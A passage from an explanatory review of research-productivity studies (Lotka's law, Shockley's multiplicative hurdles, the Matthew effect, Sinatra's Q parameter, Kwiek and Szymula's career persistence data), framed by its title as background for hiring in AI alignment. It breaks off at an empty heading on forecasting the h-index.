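# What predicts how productive a researcher will be, and how far the evidence applies to AI alignment

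## What is being predicted, and how unequal are researchers?

The science of science studies research through records such as papers, citations, grants, theses and career histories. It draws on sociology, economics, physics, computer science and library science. *Science of science* (Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes the field's purpose as finding the factors behind successful science, in the hope that policy can then produce more of it.

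Some researchers write many more papers than their colleagues, and some write papers that other people use far more. People who admit doctoral students, hire researchers or award grants would like to know in advance who these will be. This includes people who hire and fund in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend and checking that they do. Alignment is young and much of the work happens outside universities, so most of the evidence on what predicts good research comes from older sciences.

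### Productivity and impact

The data come from a few very large databases, including Web of Science, PubMed and OpenAlex, which list millions of papers with their authors, affiliations and references. Researchers count a paper's citations by finding later papers that reference it, and they trace careers by linking authors to CVs, grant records and lists of prizes. Coverage is incomplete. Over 90% of the articles in the main databases are in English, and negative results are seldom published. It is also hard to tell which papers belong to which person, because some people change their names and others share the same one. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Productivity of a Scientist*, call this a major unsolved problem.

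Productivity means the number of research outputs, usually papers, that a person produces in a given time. By 2015 the typical scientist authored or co-authored about 2.5 papers a year, according to Wang and Barabási, who attribute the recent rise in this number to larger teams. Paper counts are easy to obtain but hard to compare across fields. Over five years the average member of a US doctoral department published 1.2 papers in history and 10.5 in chemistry. This difference reflects what counts as a paper in each field at least as much as how hard people work. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, but in 2017 *US News and World Report* ranked their departments by journal articles, and the field's professional association called the result "nonsense".

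Co-authorship also complicates counting. A researcher who writes five papers, each with four colleagues, is credited with five papers if every author gets full credit and one if the authors split it equally. Full credit inflates the totals of people in big teams, while split credit can penalise physicists and astronomers, for whom big teams are normal. Some measures also weight papers by the journal's prestige. Kwiek (2026), in *Nonlinear Journal Prestige Normalized Productivity (JPNP)*, describes a simple version in which one article in a journal at the 80th percentile of its field equals two at the 40th. Under the steeper formula he proposes, it equals nearly six. He concludes from earlier reviews that no counting method is neutral, because the choice of method changes who ranks above whom.

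Impact means how much others use a piece of work. It is usually measured by counting citations within a fixed period, such as ten years, because older papers have had more time to collect them. But a citation can be a criticism or a courtesy, and the count misses engineers who use a method without writing a paper. Citations also partly reflect reputation. Fortunato and colleagues report that authors' past citations markedly raise a new paper's citations in the first years after publication.

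A person can be high on one of these quantities and low on the other. In some fields, laboratory technicians are named on more than a hundred papers, sometimes a thousand, but rarely get credit for the ideas.

### How unequal output is

Alfred Lotka made the best-known early count of papers per author in 1926. He took 6,891 authors from *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of the chemical literature, for 1907 to 1916, and a smaller set of physicists, and tallied how many had written one paper, two papers and so on. He found that the number of authors with *n* papers is proportional to 1/*n*², a pattern known as Lotka's law. For every hundred authors with one paper, there are 25 with two and about 11 with three. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to about 1.645, so authors with one paper make up 1/1.645 of the total, or 61%. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977)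 gives Lotka's own figure as about 60%.

A modern count can stand beside the prediction. *Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity* (2021) covers 23,767 authors of research on brain concussion.

| Papers written | Authors per 100 single-paper authors, under Lotka's law | Share of all authors, under Lotka's law | Share of all authors, brain concussion research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60.8% | 70.1% |
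| 2 | 25 | 15.2% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 11 | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| 4 or more | 28 | 17.3% | 9.9% |

The data follow the general shape of Lotka's law, but include more one-time authors and fewer regular ones than it predicts. Such results are typical. Nicholls (1989), in *Bibliometric modeling processes and the empirical validity of Lotka's Law*, judged the many tests of the law mostly incomparable and inconclusive because researchers had fitted it in such different ways.

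Lotka's data fit an exponent of 2 only approximately. *Power-law distributions, the h-index, and Google Scholar (GS) citations* (2014) reports that his best estimates were 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. He also left out the most prolific chemists. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) shows that he cut the chemistry data off at 30 works per author, although the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346. The cut removed about a sixth of all the works, including the data most relevant to exceptional researchers.

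Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, proposed a simpler rule in 1963. Under his square-root law, if a field has N authors, the most productive √N of them write half of its papers, so in a field of 10,000 authors, 100 would write half of the literature. The rule remains popular in management writing, but it does not follow from Lotka's law. In a small field that obeys Lotka's law, 100 of the 155 authors might have one paper each and nobody more than ten. Price's rule implies that the top 12 authors wrote half of this field's papers, but they wrote 28%, and it takes the top 32 to reach half. *Price distribution*, a paper that worked out the exact probability distribution the rule requires, found no empirical support for it as a model of publication.

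Large modern datasets show the same pattern. Wang and Barabási describe a study of more than 15 million scientists between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1% of them published at least one paper every year, but this group produced 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations. Price's rule predicts that half the papers would come from fewer than 4,000 people, the square root of 15 million, whereas this group of roughly 150,000 produced less than half. The comparison is rough because the study selected steady publishers rather than the most prolific ones, but Price's rule is still far off. Output is nevertheless extremely concentrated, even allowing for shared papers, which raise the totals of people in large teams.

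### Abilities that multiply

Most human performance varies much less than this. In the 2016 Olympic 100 metres final, the winner ran 9.81 seconds and the third man 9.91. William Shockley, who co-invented the transistor and later became notorious for advocating eugenics, noticed the contrast while managing researchers at Bell Laboratories. He collected publication records from several laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven, and reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some individuals published at least fifty times as fast as others.

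His explanation was that a paper has to clear a series of hurdles. The researcher must find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and make the changes that the journal asks for. Failure at any one of them means no paper. If *p*₁ is a person's chance of clearing the first hurdle, *p*₂ the second and so on, the rate of output is proportional to the product:

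*N* ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈

Small advantages then compound. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight steps produces about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). Someone who is twice as good at three steps and equal at the rest produces eight times as much. A severe weakness at one step also lowers the whole product, so a person who almost never finishes a draft publishes almost nothing, however good their ideas are.

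The same reasoning gives the shape of the whole distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution (a bell curve). So the logarithm of output is roughly normal, which makes output itself roughly log-normal. In a log-normal distribution, each standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) up the bell curve multiplies output by the same factor. Suppose that the median researcher writes 10 papers in a career and that this factor is three. A researcher one standard deviation above the median then writes 30 papers, and a researcher two above writes 90, a level that about 2% of researchers exceed. The average is 18 papers, and about 70% of researchers write fewer than that.

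A log-normal curve describes the output of more than three million authors in INSPECT, a database of technical literature, from 1969 to 2004. Zener (1970) pointed out that Shockley's own samples were too small to distinguish a log-normal distribution from the alternatives. He also fitted the same data very well with three factors, which he interpreted as curiosity, intellectual tools and drive. The good fit is therefore some evidence that the factors multiply, but very little evidence for Shockley's particular list of eight. It is also doubtful that the factors are independent. Someone who takes criticism well probably also makes the changes a journal asks for, and when strengths are correlated, output differs even more between people.

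Shockley advised laboratory managers to pay whatever it took to hire the best-paid researchers, because they earned perhaps 50 to 100% more than their colleagues but produced many times as much. That advice assumes that the high output is due to the researchers themselves and would continue at a new employer.

### Advantages that accumulate

The rival explanation is cumulative advantage, in which early success brings resources and recognition that make later success more likely. It doesn't require any difference in ability. For example, a young researcher with one good paper gets a grant, the grant pays for students, and the students' work leads to more papers. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton, drawing on work with Harriet Zuckerman, described how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this part of the process the Matthew effect, after the verse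 in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more.

Price's general theory of cumulative advantage processes (1976) showed that success breeding success can generate an inverse-square law as a limiting case. In a simplified version, every researcher starts with one paper and the same talent. The chance of writing another paper is proportional to the number already written, and people leave research at random times. The result is the Yule distribution, whose tail has the same form as Lotka's law, as *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) shows. With the exponent set to match Lotka's, half of the researchers end with one paper, a sixth with two and a twelfth with three. A few end with hundreds, purely through luck and long careers.

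A snapshot of output cannot show which account is right, because both predict many people with few papers and a few people with very many. Small differences at the top of the distribution might in principle separate the two accounts, but data are scarcest there, and real careers presumably mix both processes. When readers of *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's commentary on the 1957 paper, raised the Matthew effect, the ecologist conceded that it might be the true answer. He said he preferred the hurdles because they were more hopeful and more useful to him.

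Tracking researchers over time is of limited help in telling Shockley's account from Merton's, because both predict that people who have published a lot will go on to publish a lot. In Shockley's account past papers are a sign of ability, while in Merton's they are a source of advantage. The difference matters a great deal to funders. Backing prolific researchers finds talent if ability drives output, but if advantage drives it, the same money might have made someone else just as prolific.

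### Reading the evidence

More generally, a factor can predict research performance without causing it. Wang and Barabási note that researchers who skip even a single year of publishing have substantially lower average impact. This may be useful for forecasting, but publishing a hurried paper to fill the gap would not necessarily raise a researcher's impact, because illness, a lost grant or a weak laboratory could cause both the gap and the low citations. Someone choosing between candidates can use a predictor without knowing why it works, as long as the conditions behind it stay the same, but designing a training programme requires knowing the cause.

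The best evidence on causes comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances almost at random. For example, cloudy weather reduces an astronomer's observing time for reasons unrelated to talent. If astronomers who had cloudier nights go on to have worse careers, telescope time itself probably matters.

Many career studies also use unrepresentative samples. Researchers who left early tend to be missing, because long publication records are easier to analyse and to assign to the right person. In an invented example, a thousand people choose risky projects, and 50 of them succeed, stay in research and collect 500 citations each. Another thousand choose safe projects, and 700 of them stay and collect 60 each. Among those who stayed, the risky group has more than eight times as many citations per person. Among everyone who started, counting zero for those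 who left, the risky group averages 25 citations and the safe group 42. An early study by Wayne Dennis, which Wang and Barabási cite for the link between productivity and eminence, drew on 71 members of the US National Academy of Sciences and eminent Europeans. Because these people were chosen for being elected or famous, their careers can't be used to work out what usually becomes of a prolific researcher.

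Lastly, a difference between group averages may be real, and large enough to matter for policy, while saying little about one person. Suppose that the graduates of one department average half a standard deviation more output than those of another, with the usual bell-shaped spread on a log scale. Pick one graduate from each at random, and the one from the stronger department will be ahead about 64% of the time, where a coin would manage 50%. Correlations mislead in a similar way. A predictor that correlates at 0.3 with later output accounts for 9% of the variation and shrinks the typical error of a forecast by about 5%. It can still earn its keep over many decisions: taking the top tenth of a large pool on such a predictor would raise average later output by about half a standard deviation. (Correlations also look weaker in studies that include only people who already passed a selection on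 the predictor, an effect called range restriction.)

80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review from a careers-advice organisation, applies the same caution to the inequality of output as a whole. An often-cited claim is that the top tenth of scientists get five times more citations over a career than the other nine tenths. The review says such gaps can matter a great deal but are often oversold, and it focuses on how much people differ *predictably*. Career citation totals include citations from lucky projects, so how much of the gap was predictable depends on how much is due to the researcher rather than to luck. One model tries to isolate the researcher's share as a stable personal factor called the Q parameter.

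## How much of a paper's impact is due to the researcher, and how much to chance?

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues introduced the Q parameter in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They studied how much a scientist's most successful work depends on the number of papers they write, luck, and something lasting about the person. From 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, they selected 2,887 for the main analysis. Each had a publication record spanning at least 20 years, with ten or more papers and at least one every five years. They measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it had ten years after publication. They counted only citations from other *Physical Review* papers, so the counts are low, and just 5% of these physicists ever wrote a paper with 200 or more.

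### The random-impact rule

Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first one. But output varies over a career, and a period with many papers is more likely to include the most-cited one, so this pattern doesn't by itself confirm the old idea that scientists do their best work young.

To separate the two explanations, Sinatra and colleagues kept every paper at its original date and randomly reassigned each physicist's citation counts among that physicist's own papers. If physicists did their best work at a particular career stage, the timing of the top paper should have differed between the real and shuffled careers, but it was statistically indistinguishable. Impact also did not build up before the top paper or stay high after it.

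A researcher's most-cited paper is equally likely to be at any place in their sequence of papers, a result called the random-impact rule. Someone who writes 10 papers in their first decade, 30 in the second and 10 in the third has a 60% chance of writing the best one in the second decade, because 60% of the papers are there. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in physics for his first published paper, while John Fenn won one in chemistry for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Sinatra and colleagues also found that the rule held in six other disciplines, that it held for people who worked alone, and that it held when they divided the credit for a paper unevenly among its authors.

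The timing of a career's biggest hit is almost as random for open-source programmers as it is for researchers. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) measured a programmer's impact by how many other software packages came to depend on their work. The biggest hits came slightly early, but they fell in a different tenth of the career from the one pure chance predicts in only 2 to 4% of careers.

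American professors are an exception. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 of them for five years before and after tenure, the permanent contract that US universities grant or refuse after a trial period. Each professor's most-cited paper tended to come before tenure, whereas in comparison groups, including researchers at government laboratories, its timing was random. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that the deadline brings out people's best work. They also find that professors do more unusual and riskier research after tenure. Selection probably explains part of the pattern too, because universities grant tenure to people whose early papers did well. Some of those papers were lucky, and there is no reason to expect the same luck afterwards.

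### Why chance alone does not fit

If a researcher's best paper comes at random within their career, the differences between careers may be random too. Every paper would then have the same chance of success, and the most successful researchers would tend to be those who published the most. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has long argued for something close to this. He holds that a creative person's hits are, on average, proportional to their total output, so prolific people succeed more often mainly because they try more often.

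Sinatra and colleagues simulated physicists' careers as a pure lottery, giving each physicist a realistic number of papers and drawing every paper's citations from one common pool. The simulation reproduced the random timing of the top paper, but not the way its impact rises with the number of papers. In the real data, physicists whose other papers were cited more also had more highly cited top papers, whereas in a pure lottery the two would be almost unrelated.

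So they added a personal factor:

*c* = *Q* × *p*

Here *c* is a paper's citations after ten years, *p* is the project's potential, and *Q* is a number that is the same for all of a researcher's papers. Everyone draws *p* from the same distribution. The model is meant to describe researchers who find projects mostly by luck and then do more or less with them, depending on their *Q*. A high-impact paper usually needs both a high *Q* and a high *p*, but anyone can write a low-impact paper if they draw a low *p*.

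In logarithms this becomes log *c* = log *Q* + log *p*, so log *Q* can be estimated as the average of the logarithms of a person's citation counts minus the average of log *p*, which is 0.92 for the physicists. Averaging logarithms limits the effect of a single famous paper. If someone had 100 papers with 10 citations each, and one of them had 1,000 instead, the ordinary average would roughly double, but *Q* would rise by only about 5%. Three physicists in the sample had about 100 papers each, but their *Q* values were 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49, so their typical papers differed greatly in impact.

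Sinatra and colleagues then estimated how much each quantity varies and how much each pair varies together. In the table, *N* is the number of papers in a career. The diagonal gives the variances, and the other cells give the covariances, which are zero when two quantities are unrelated.

| | log *p* | log *Q* | log *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| log *p* | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log *Q* | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
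| log *N* | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The researcher accounts for about 18% of the variance in a single paper's log impact (0.21 of 1.14), and luck accounts for the remaining 0.93. An increase of one standard deviation in *Q* multiplies a paper's impact by about 1.6, compared with about 2.6 for luck.

The share due to luck is similar elsewhere. *Researcher capacity estimation based on the Q model* (Forthmann, 2023) refitted the model to 20,296 scientists from many disciplines and attributed about 80% of the variation to luck. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to film, music and books and found results consistent with those for science.

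"Luck" is a loose name for the other 80%, however. Forthmann points out that *p* is a residual, covering everything about a paper's impact that a constant personal factor does not explain. It includes the paper's subject, its timing, and the extra effort a researcher puts into a favourite project. If a researcher consistently chooses good problems, the model counts that as part of their *Q*, although the story about random projects suggests otherwise. The 18% is therefore the share that stays with the person from paper to paper, and part of the remainder may be skill that varies between papers.

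### How many papers it takes to judge a researcher

*Q*'s 18% share applies to a single paper. Its share is larger for a researcher's typical impact over many papers, because good and bad luck tends to cancel out while *Q* stays the same. If one physicist is a standard deviation above another in log *Q*, the published variances imply that the first physicist's next paper will have more impact than the second's about 63% of the time. If each writes 20 papers, the first physicist's typical impact will be higher about 93% of the time.

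Reliability measures this directly. It is the share of the variation in a measured score that reflects lasting differences between people. Suppose the score is the average log impact of a person's *n* papers. This average equals log *Q* plus the average of *n* draws of luck. The variance of log *Q* between people is 0.21 however many papers they write, while the variance of the averaged luck shrinks to 0.93/*n*. So:

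reliability = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/*n*) = 0.21*n* / (0.21*n* + 0.93)

The figures in the table come from putting Sinatra and colleagues' variances into the formula. Their paper does not report these figures. The last column shows what to expect from a researcher whose papers so far have had four times the typical impact.

| Papers in the record | Reliability | Best guess for the typical impact of future papers |
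|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.3 times the norm |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 0.82 | 3.1 times |
| 50 | 0.92 | 3.6 times |

The best guess about how well a researcher's future papers will do is always closer to the norm than their record is, because an outstanding record usually includes some good luck. When the record is only three papers, most of the apparent advantage disappears from the estimate. Someone whose first three papers did four times as well as usual is still a much better bet than average, but their next papers should be expected to do less than four times as well.

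Forthmann's estimates agree closely. He found that a researcher needs about seven papers to reach a reliability of 0.64, a common minimum for research purposes, and about seventeen to reach 0.81, a common minimum for high-stakes decisions about individuals. Many applicants for academic jobs have fewer. Ibrahim and Zaki split each programmer's works into two random halves and compared the halves' average impact. The correlation was 0.29 for programmers with at least three works and 0.53 for those with at least ten.

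*Predicting Scientific Success* (Williams 2016), a news report on the study, relays a more optimistic claim from Sinatra and colleagues, that as few as ten papers can determine a researcher's *Q*. By the formula, an estimate from ten papers still has a typical error of nearly 30% in either direction. Staša Milojević, an informatics researcher outside the study, told Williams that the random timing of top papers was encouraging, because "until the very last paper, there is hope", but that a stable *Q* was worse news for people who start with a low one. How bad the news is depends on how many papers they have written, because a low *Q* estimated from only a few papers may be wrong.

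The formula also assumes that each paper's luck is independent of the others'. Papers from the same project, or with the same well-known co-author, share some of their luck, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated papers. The same is true when good papers cluster in hot streaks. The reliabilities in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high. The Q-model leaves out hot streaks because it treats *Q* as constant, but *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) includes them in its own model.

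### How well Q predicts

If *Q* is a lasting trait, the two halves of a career should give about the same value. Sinatra and colleagues compared the halves for 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95.1% of them, the difference was no larger than chance would produce if *Q* had never changed. Large changes in *Q* therefore can't be common, but moderate ones could be. With only 25 papers in each half, luck alone can make the two estimates differ by a factor of up to about 1.7, so a physicist whose *Q* rose by 50% would usually still fall within the range expected from chance.

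They also used *Q* to forecast the h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of a person's papers have at least *h* citations each. They took physicists with at least 100 papers, estimated *Q* from the first 20, and predicted the h-index at paper 40. The true value was within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of them. When they used the first 50 papers to predict the h-index at paper 70, the share rose to 81%. If the margins of error were right, it would be about 95%, so careers are less predictable than the model implies. The task was also easier than it sounds, because the first 20 papers count towards the h-index at paper 40, and the forecast assumes that the physicist will write the other 20.

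In a harder test, Forthmann estimated *Q* from a random half of each scientist's papers and used it to predict the citations of each paper in the other half. The predictions correlated with the actual citations at only 0.22, which is unsurprising if a single paper's impact is mostly luck.

Prizes can be used to check *Q* against something other than citations. Sinatra and colleagues ranked the physicists by *Q*, number of papers, total citations, h-index and citations of their top paper, then compared how high the Nobel laureates came in each ranking. The laureates came highest when ranked by *Q* and lowest when ranked by number of papers, while the other three measures performed about equally well. *Q* was also the best predictor when estimated from early papers alone, which makes it less likely that the result arose because the prize raised the laureates' citations. But laureates are a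 tiny and unusual group, and a good reputation helps with both prizes and citations.

### What else Q might measure

Everyone in Sinatra and colleagues' main sample had lasted at least 20 years in physics. They acknowledge that this leaves out young scientists who quit after a few papers, although the random-impact rule still held when they included everyone in the database. Forthmann set no minimum career length and still got nearly the same split between researcher and luck. But only three of his 20,296 scientists had written just one paper, whereas under Lotka's law about 60% of authors have, so his sample also misses most of the people who leave quickly.

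The missing people could bias the reliability figures in either direction. If people with a low *Q* tend to leave, the remaining sample has a narrower range of *Q* than a pool of applicants, and *Q* would distinguish between applicants better than the table suggests. If unlucky people tend to leave, those who stay had better luck than average with their early papers, so their early records overstate how well they will do later.

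*Q* may also have little to do with ability. Sinatra and colleagues say they do not know how far it depends on education, workplace, gender or the size of a person's research community, and that the mathematics would be the same if it measured such things instead. Forthmann's sample mixed disciplines without adjusting for how much each one cites, so some of the differences in *Q* there are probably differences between fields. Sinatra and colleagues did find that leaving out any one co-author had little effect on a person's *Q*, which suggests that no single collaborator was responsible for it.

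Reputation is harder to rule out, because *Q* would also be stable if well-known people's papers attracted more citations whatever their quality. Scientists appear to copy many of their references from other papers' reference lists, which favours papers that already have citations. One estimate, based on misprints that spread from list to list, is that about 80% of references are copied. According to *Exploring the dynamics of external and self-citations* (2025), close to 70% of citations in a pooled sample of scientists fit the rule that papers gain citations in proportion to the number they already have, and the rule mattered more for authors with more citations per paper.

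Copying of this kind brings more citations to papers that have already been cited by luck, but in its simple form it can't explain why the same people keep writing highly cited papers. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) presents an extended copying model that explains this without assuming hidden differences in talent. So the citation data alone don't establish whether researchers differ in talent.

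Ibrahim and Zaki tried to distinguish a lasting factor from momentum, in which one success lifts the next few works and then wears off. Momentum makes only neighbouring works in a career similar in impact, while a lasting factor makes distant works similar too. They found a lasting factor in all 54 versions of their analysis, and in their main version it explained about a quarter of the variation in impact, not far from the figures for scientists. They could not determine how much momentum there was. The lasting factor's share of the similarity between works was 18%, 35% or 100%, depending on which half of the data they used and how they handled a gap in the records.

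Even the lasting part need not be skill alone. Ibrahim and Zaki call it positional advantage because it combines skill with visibility and a good position on the platform. Programmers judge each other's code partly by who wrote it, and experiments with artificial cultural markets have shown that social influence can weaken the link between quality and success. An employer who hires someone for a high *Q* may find that part of it depended on the person's old laboratory.

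Psychometricians, who study how to measure human traits, have also pointed out that many measures of research performance, such as total citations, add up over papers, so they may mostly measure output. Forthmann, Beisemann and colleagues tested this on 254 German social scientists in *Reliable individual differences in researcher performance capacity estimates*. They combined five indicators, including total citations and the number of papers in the top 10% of the field, into one score of research capacity. The score's reliability was 0.96, but it fell to between 0.47 and 0.60, depending on the model, once they adjusted for the logarithm of each person's number of papers. Much of the score's reliability therefore came from differences in how many papers people had written.

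In a second sample, of 3,940 social scientists, reliability stayed at about 0.98 after the adjustment. Forthmann and colleagues suggest this was because the indicators overlapped. Several counted the same citations, first for all papers and then for those where the person was the only, first or last author, so they were bound to correlate.

This criticism applies less to *Q*, which is an average per paper and doesn't automatically grow with output. But it does show that "reliability" can mean two things. Psychometricians call a composite score reliable if its indicators give similar results for the same set of papers, but a single lucky paper can raise all of them. The formula for *Q* concerns whether one set of papers predicts another, which is what someone hiring a researcher needs to know.

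### Quantity and quality

The evidence suggests that researchers who write more papers also write slightly better ones. Among the physicists, the covariance of 0.09 between log *Q* and log *N* amounts to a correlation of 0.34, and Forthmann found 0.13 to 0.15 in his larger and more varied sample. The physicists' data imply that a physicist with twice as many papers as another has a *Q* about 20% higher on average. Simonton is therefore roughly right about averages, because hits across many researchers rise about in line with output, or a little faster. But people with the same output differ a great deal in how often they succeed, which a pure lottery doesn't account for.

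The odds that a given paper becomes a hit are also only roughly constant within a career. Among the professors whom Tripodi and colleagues followed, the average publication rate stayed near its peak after tenure, but the number of papers that reached the top 5% for their field and year fell. Selection of people with lucky early papers could again explain some of the fall.

A high *Q* helps more than high output in producing one exceptional paper. Under the model, a physicist with a median *Q* and 100 papers has about a 2% chance that at least one of them will reach 200 citations. Doubling the number of papers raises that chance to between 3% and 4%, while raising *Q* by one standard deviation raises it to about 9%. Sinatra and colleagues calculate that someone with a *Q* of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before the best of them can be expected to reach 30 citations, whereas someone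 with a *Q* of 10 and the same output can expect about 250 for their best paper. Doubling output adds seven expected citations to the first researcher's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

They conclude that writing more does little for researchers with a low *Q*. But both researchers gain about the same proportion, a little over a fifth. Writing more also matters much more for a researcher's total contribution than for their best paper, since doubling the number of papers at the same *Q* roughly doubles total citations.

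These comparisons are between researchers who already write different amounts. A researcher who decided to write twice as much might have to work half as long on each paper, which could lower *Q*. Sinatra and colleagues suggest that cumulative advantage may also explain part of the link between *Q* and output. They find that physicists whose first ten papers had more impact were slightly more likely to stay in research.

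## Do researchers who publish early and well go on doing so?

If researchers differ in lasting ways, those who publish a lot early in their careers should still publish a lot later. Most of the evidence suggests that they do, at least relative to their colleagues. The largest study, Kwiek and Szymula's *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*, followed 320,564 scientists in 38 mostly rich countries and 16 disciplines of science, medicine and social science. All had been publishing for at least 25 years and were still active in 2023.

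### Staying in the top tenth

Kwiek and Szymula divided each scientist's career into three stages. The early stage covers publishing years 5 to 14, counted from the scientist's first paper, the middle stage covers years 15 to 24, and the late stage covers the most recent five years, 2019 to 2023. For each stage they calculated the scientist's yearly output, giving every co-author full credit and giving papers in highly cited journals more weight. They then ranked scientists against others in the same discipline at the same stage and split the ranking into ten equal classes.

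The classes measure output relative to colleagues, because scientists in general publish more than they used to. Someone who doubles their output while their colleagues double theirs stays in the same class. The table, calculated from Kwiek and Szymula's counts, shows what share of each early-career class was in the top tenth at mid-career.

| Position early in the career | Share in the top tenth at mid-career |
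|---|---|
| Top tenth | 52.4% |
| 80th to 90th percentile | 20.9% |
| 70th to 80th percentile | 10.3% |
| 60th to 70th percentile | 6.3% |
| 10th to 60th percentile | 1.9% |
| Bottom tenth | 0.5% |

If early and later output were unrelated, every row would show 10%. Scientists between the 70th and 80th percentiles early on therefore had only an average chance of reaching the top tenth later. If output followed a bell curve at both stages, a correlation of about 0.75 between them would produce the same 52% at the top. That is a very high correlation for research on careers.

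Of the scientists in the top tenth at mid-career, 54% were still there late in their careers. Low output was less persistent. Of those in the bottom tenth early on, 37% were there again at mid-career, and 31% of the bottom tenth at mid-career were still there late in their careers.

Moves from one extreme to the other were very rare. Between the early and middle stages, 162 of the 32,063 scientists in the bottom tenth rose to the top tenth, and 82 fell from the top tenth to the bottom. Chance alone would have produced about 3,200 moves in each direction. Between the middle and late stages, the numbers were 436 and 222. Such moves are rare partly because the two groups are so far apart. In late-career computer science, it takes about ten times as much output to enter the top tenth as to leave the bottom tenth, and in medicine about sixteen times. Physicists made the early move from bottom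 to top most often, at 1.3%, perhaps because joining a large collaboration can put someone's name on many papers at once.

Smaller studies agree on the general pattern. *Once highly productive, forever highly productive?* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2023) looked back over the careers of 2,326 Polish full professors. Of those in the top fifth as assistant professors, 53% were in the top fifth as associate professors. This is weaker persistence than in the international study, because a fifth of them would have stayed there by chance. *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes* (2024), by the same two researchers, covered 4,165 Polish associate professors and again found that extreme moves almost never happened. It also describes an Italian study by Abramo and colleagues, which followed professors who were in the top tenth in one four-year period. About 55% stayed in the top tenth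 for two periods and 35% for all three.

None of these studies shows why output persists. After adjusting for gender, citations, team size and international collaboration, Kwiek and Szymula found that researchers in the top tenth for output early in their careers had 12 to 23 times the odds of other researchers of being there at mid-career, depending on the discipline. They offer two explanations, similar to Shockley's and Merton's, but their data can't distinguish between them.

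Kwiek warns against using the results to judge individuals. In Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'* (2026), he says that publication indicators work well for very large groups but "much worse at the individual level", and that a weak early record is no reason to give up research. The table supports his warning, since nearly half of the early top tenth were no longer in the top tenth by mid-career.

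The findings are also of limited use for early decisions. Kwiek says that output is largely settled within five to ten years, but the study's early stage runs to year 14. Someone hiring a new PhD graduate has far less evidence, and a record of a few papers is unreliable. The study is also a weak guide to quality, because a paper's weight depends on how often other papers in the same journal are cited. A paper that nobody used can still count for a lot.

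### The typical career path

*The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) notes that sixty years of studies support some version of the textbook account of a research career, in which output rises quickly to an early peak and then slowly declines. It adds that these studies averaged over hundreds or thousands of people. An average can have a shape that few individuals share. If some people peak in year 3, others in year 10 and others in year 20, the average may be a gentle hump unlike any individual's trajectory.

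Way and colleagues collected over 200,000 publications by 2,453 professors at all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award PhDs. The average did follow the textbook account. Output rose for about five years after hiring, declined slowly for another five and then levelled off. To see how many individuals did the same, they took the 1,091 professors who had been employed for 10 to 25 years and fitted two joined straight lines to each one's yearly number of papers:

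*f*(*t*) = *b* + *m*₁*t* up to year *t**

*f*(*t*) = *b* + *m*₁*t** + *m*₂(*t* − *t**) after year *t**

Here *b* is the number of papers a year at the start, *t** is the year in which the trend changes, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the yearly changes in output before and after it. A textbook career has to rise at first (*m*₁ above zero), decline later (*m*₂ below zero), change direction within ten years, and fall more slowly than it rose. Only 20.1% of the professors met all four conditions. Peak years also varied widely. The fifth year was the most common, but only 42% of the professors peaked within the first six years, and some peaked at the very end of their record.

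Not all of the remaining 80% followed some other clear pattern. For two thirds of the professors, two lines did not fit convincingly better than one, sometimes because output rose or fell steadily and sometimes because it varied too much from year to year for a bend to stand out. This test is demanding with only 10 to 25 yearly counts per person, and some careers that did follow the textbook pattern probably failed it. The sample also leaves out everyone who retired or left academia before 2011. Still, the study shows that the textbook account is a poor guide to any one professor's output.

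This is compatible with Kwiek and Szymula's results because they compared people's rank over long periods, while Way and colleagues studied the ups and downs within a career. Suppose that one professor publishes 3, 9, 4, 8 and 6 papers in successive years and another publishes 1, 0, 2, 1 and 1. Both vary from year to year, but the first always publishes more. So it is much easier to predict which of two researchers will publish more over a decade than to predict anyone's output next year, and one or two years with few papers are weak evidence of decline.

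### Forecasting the h-index

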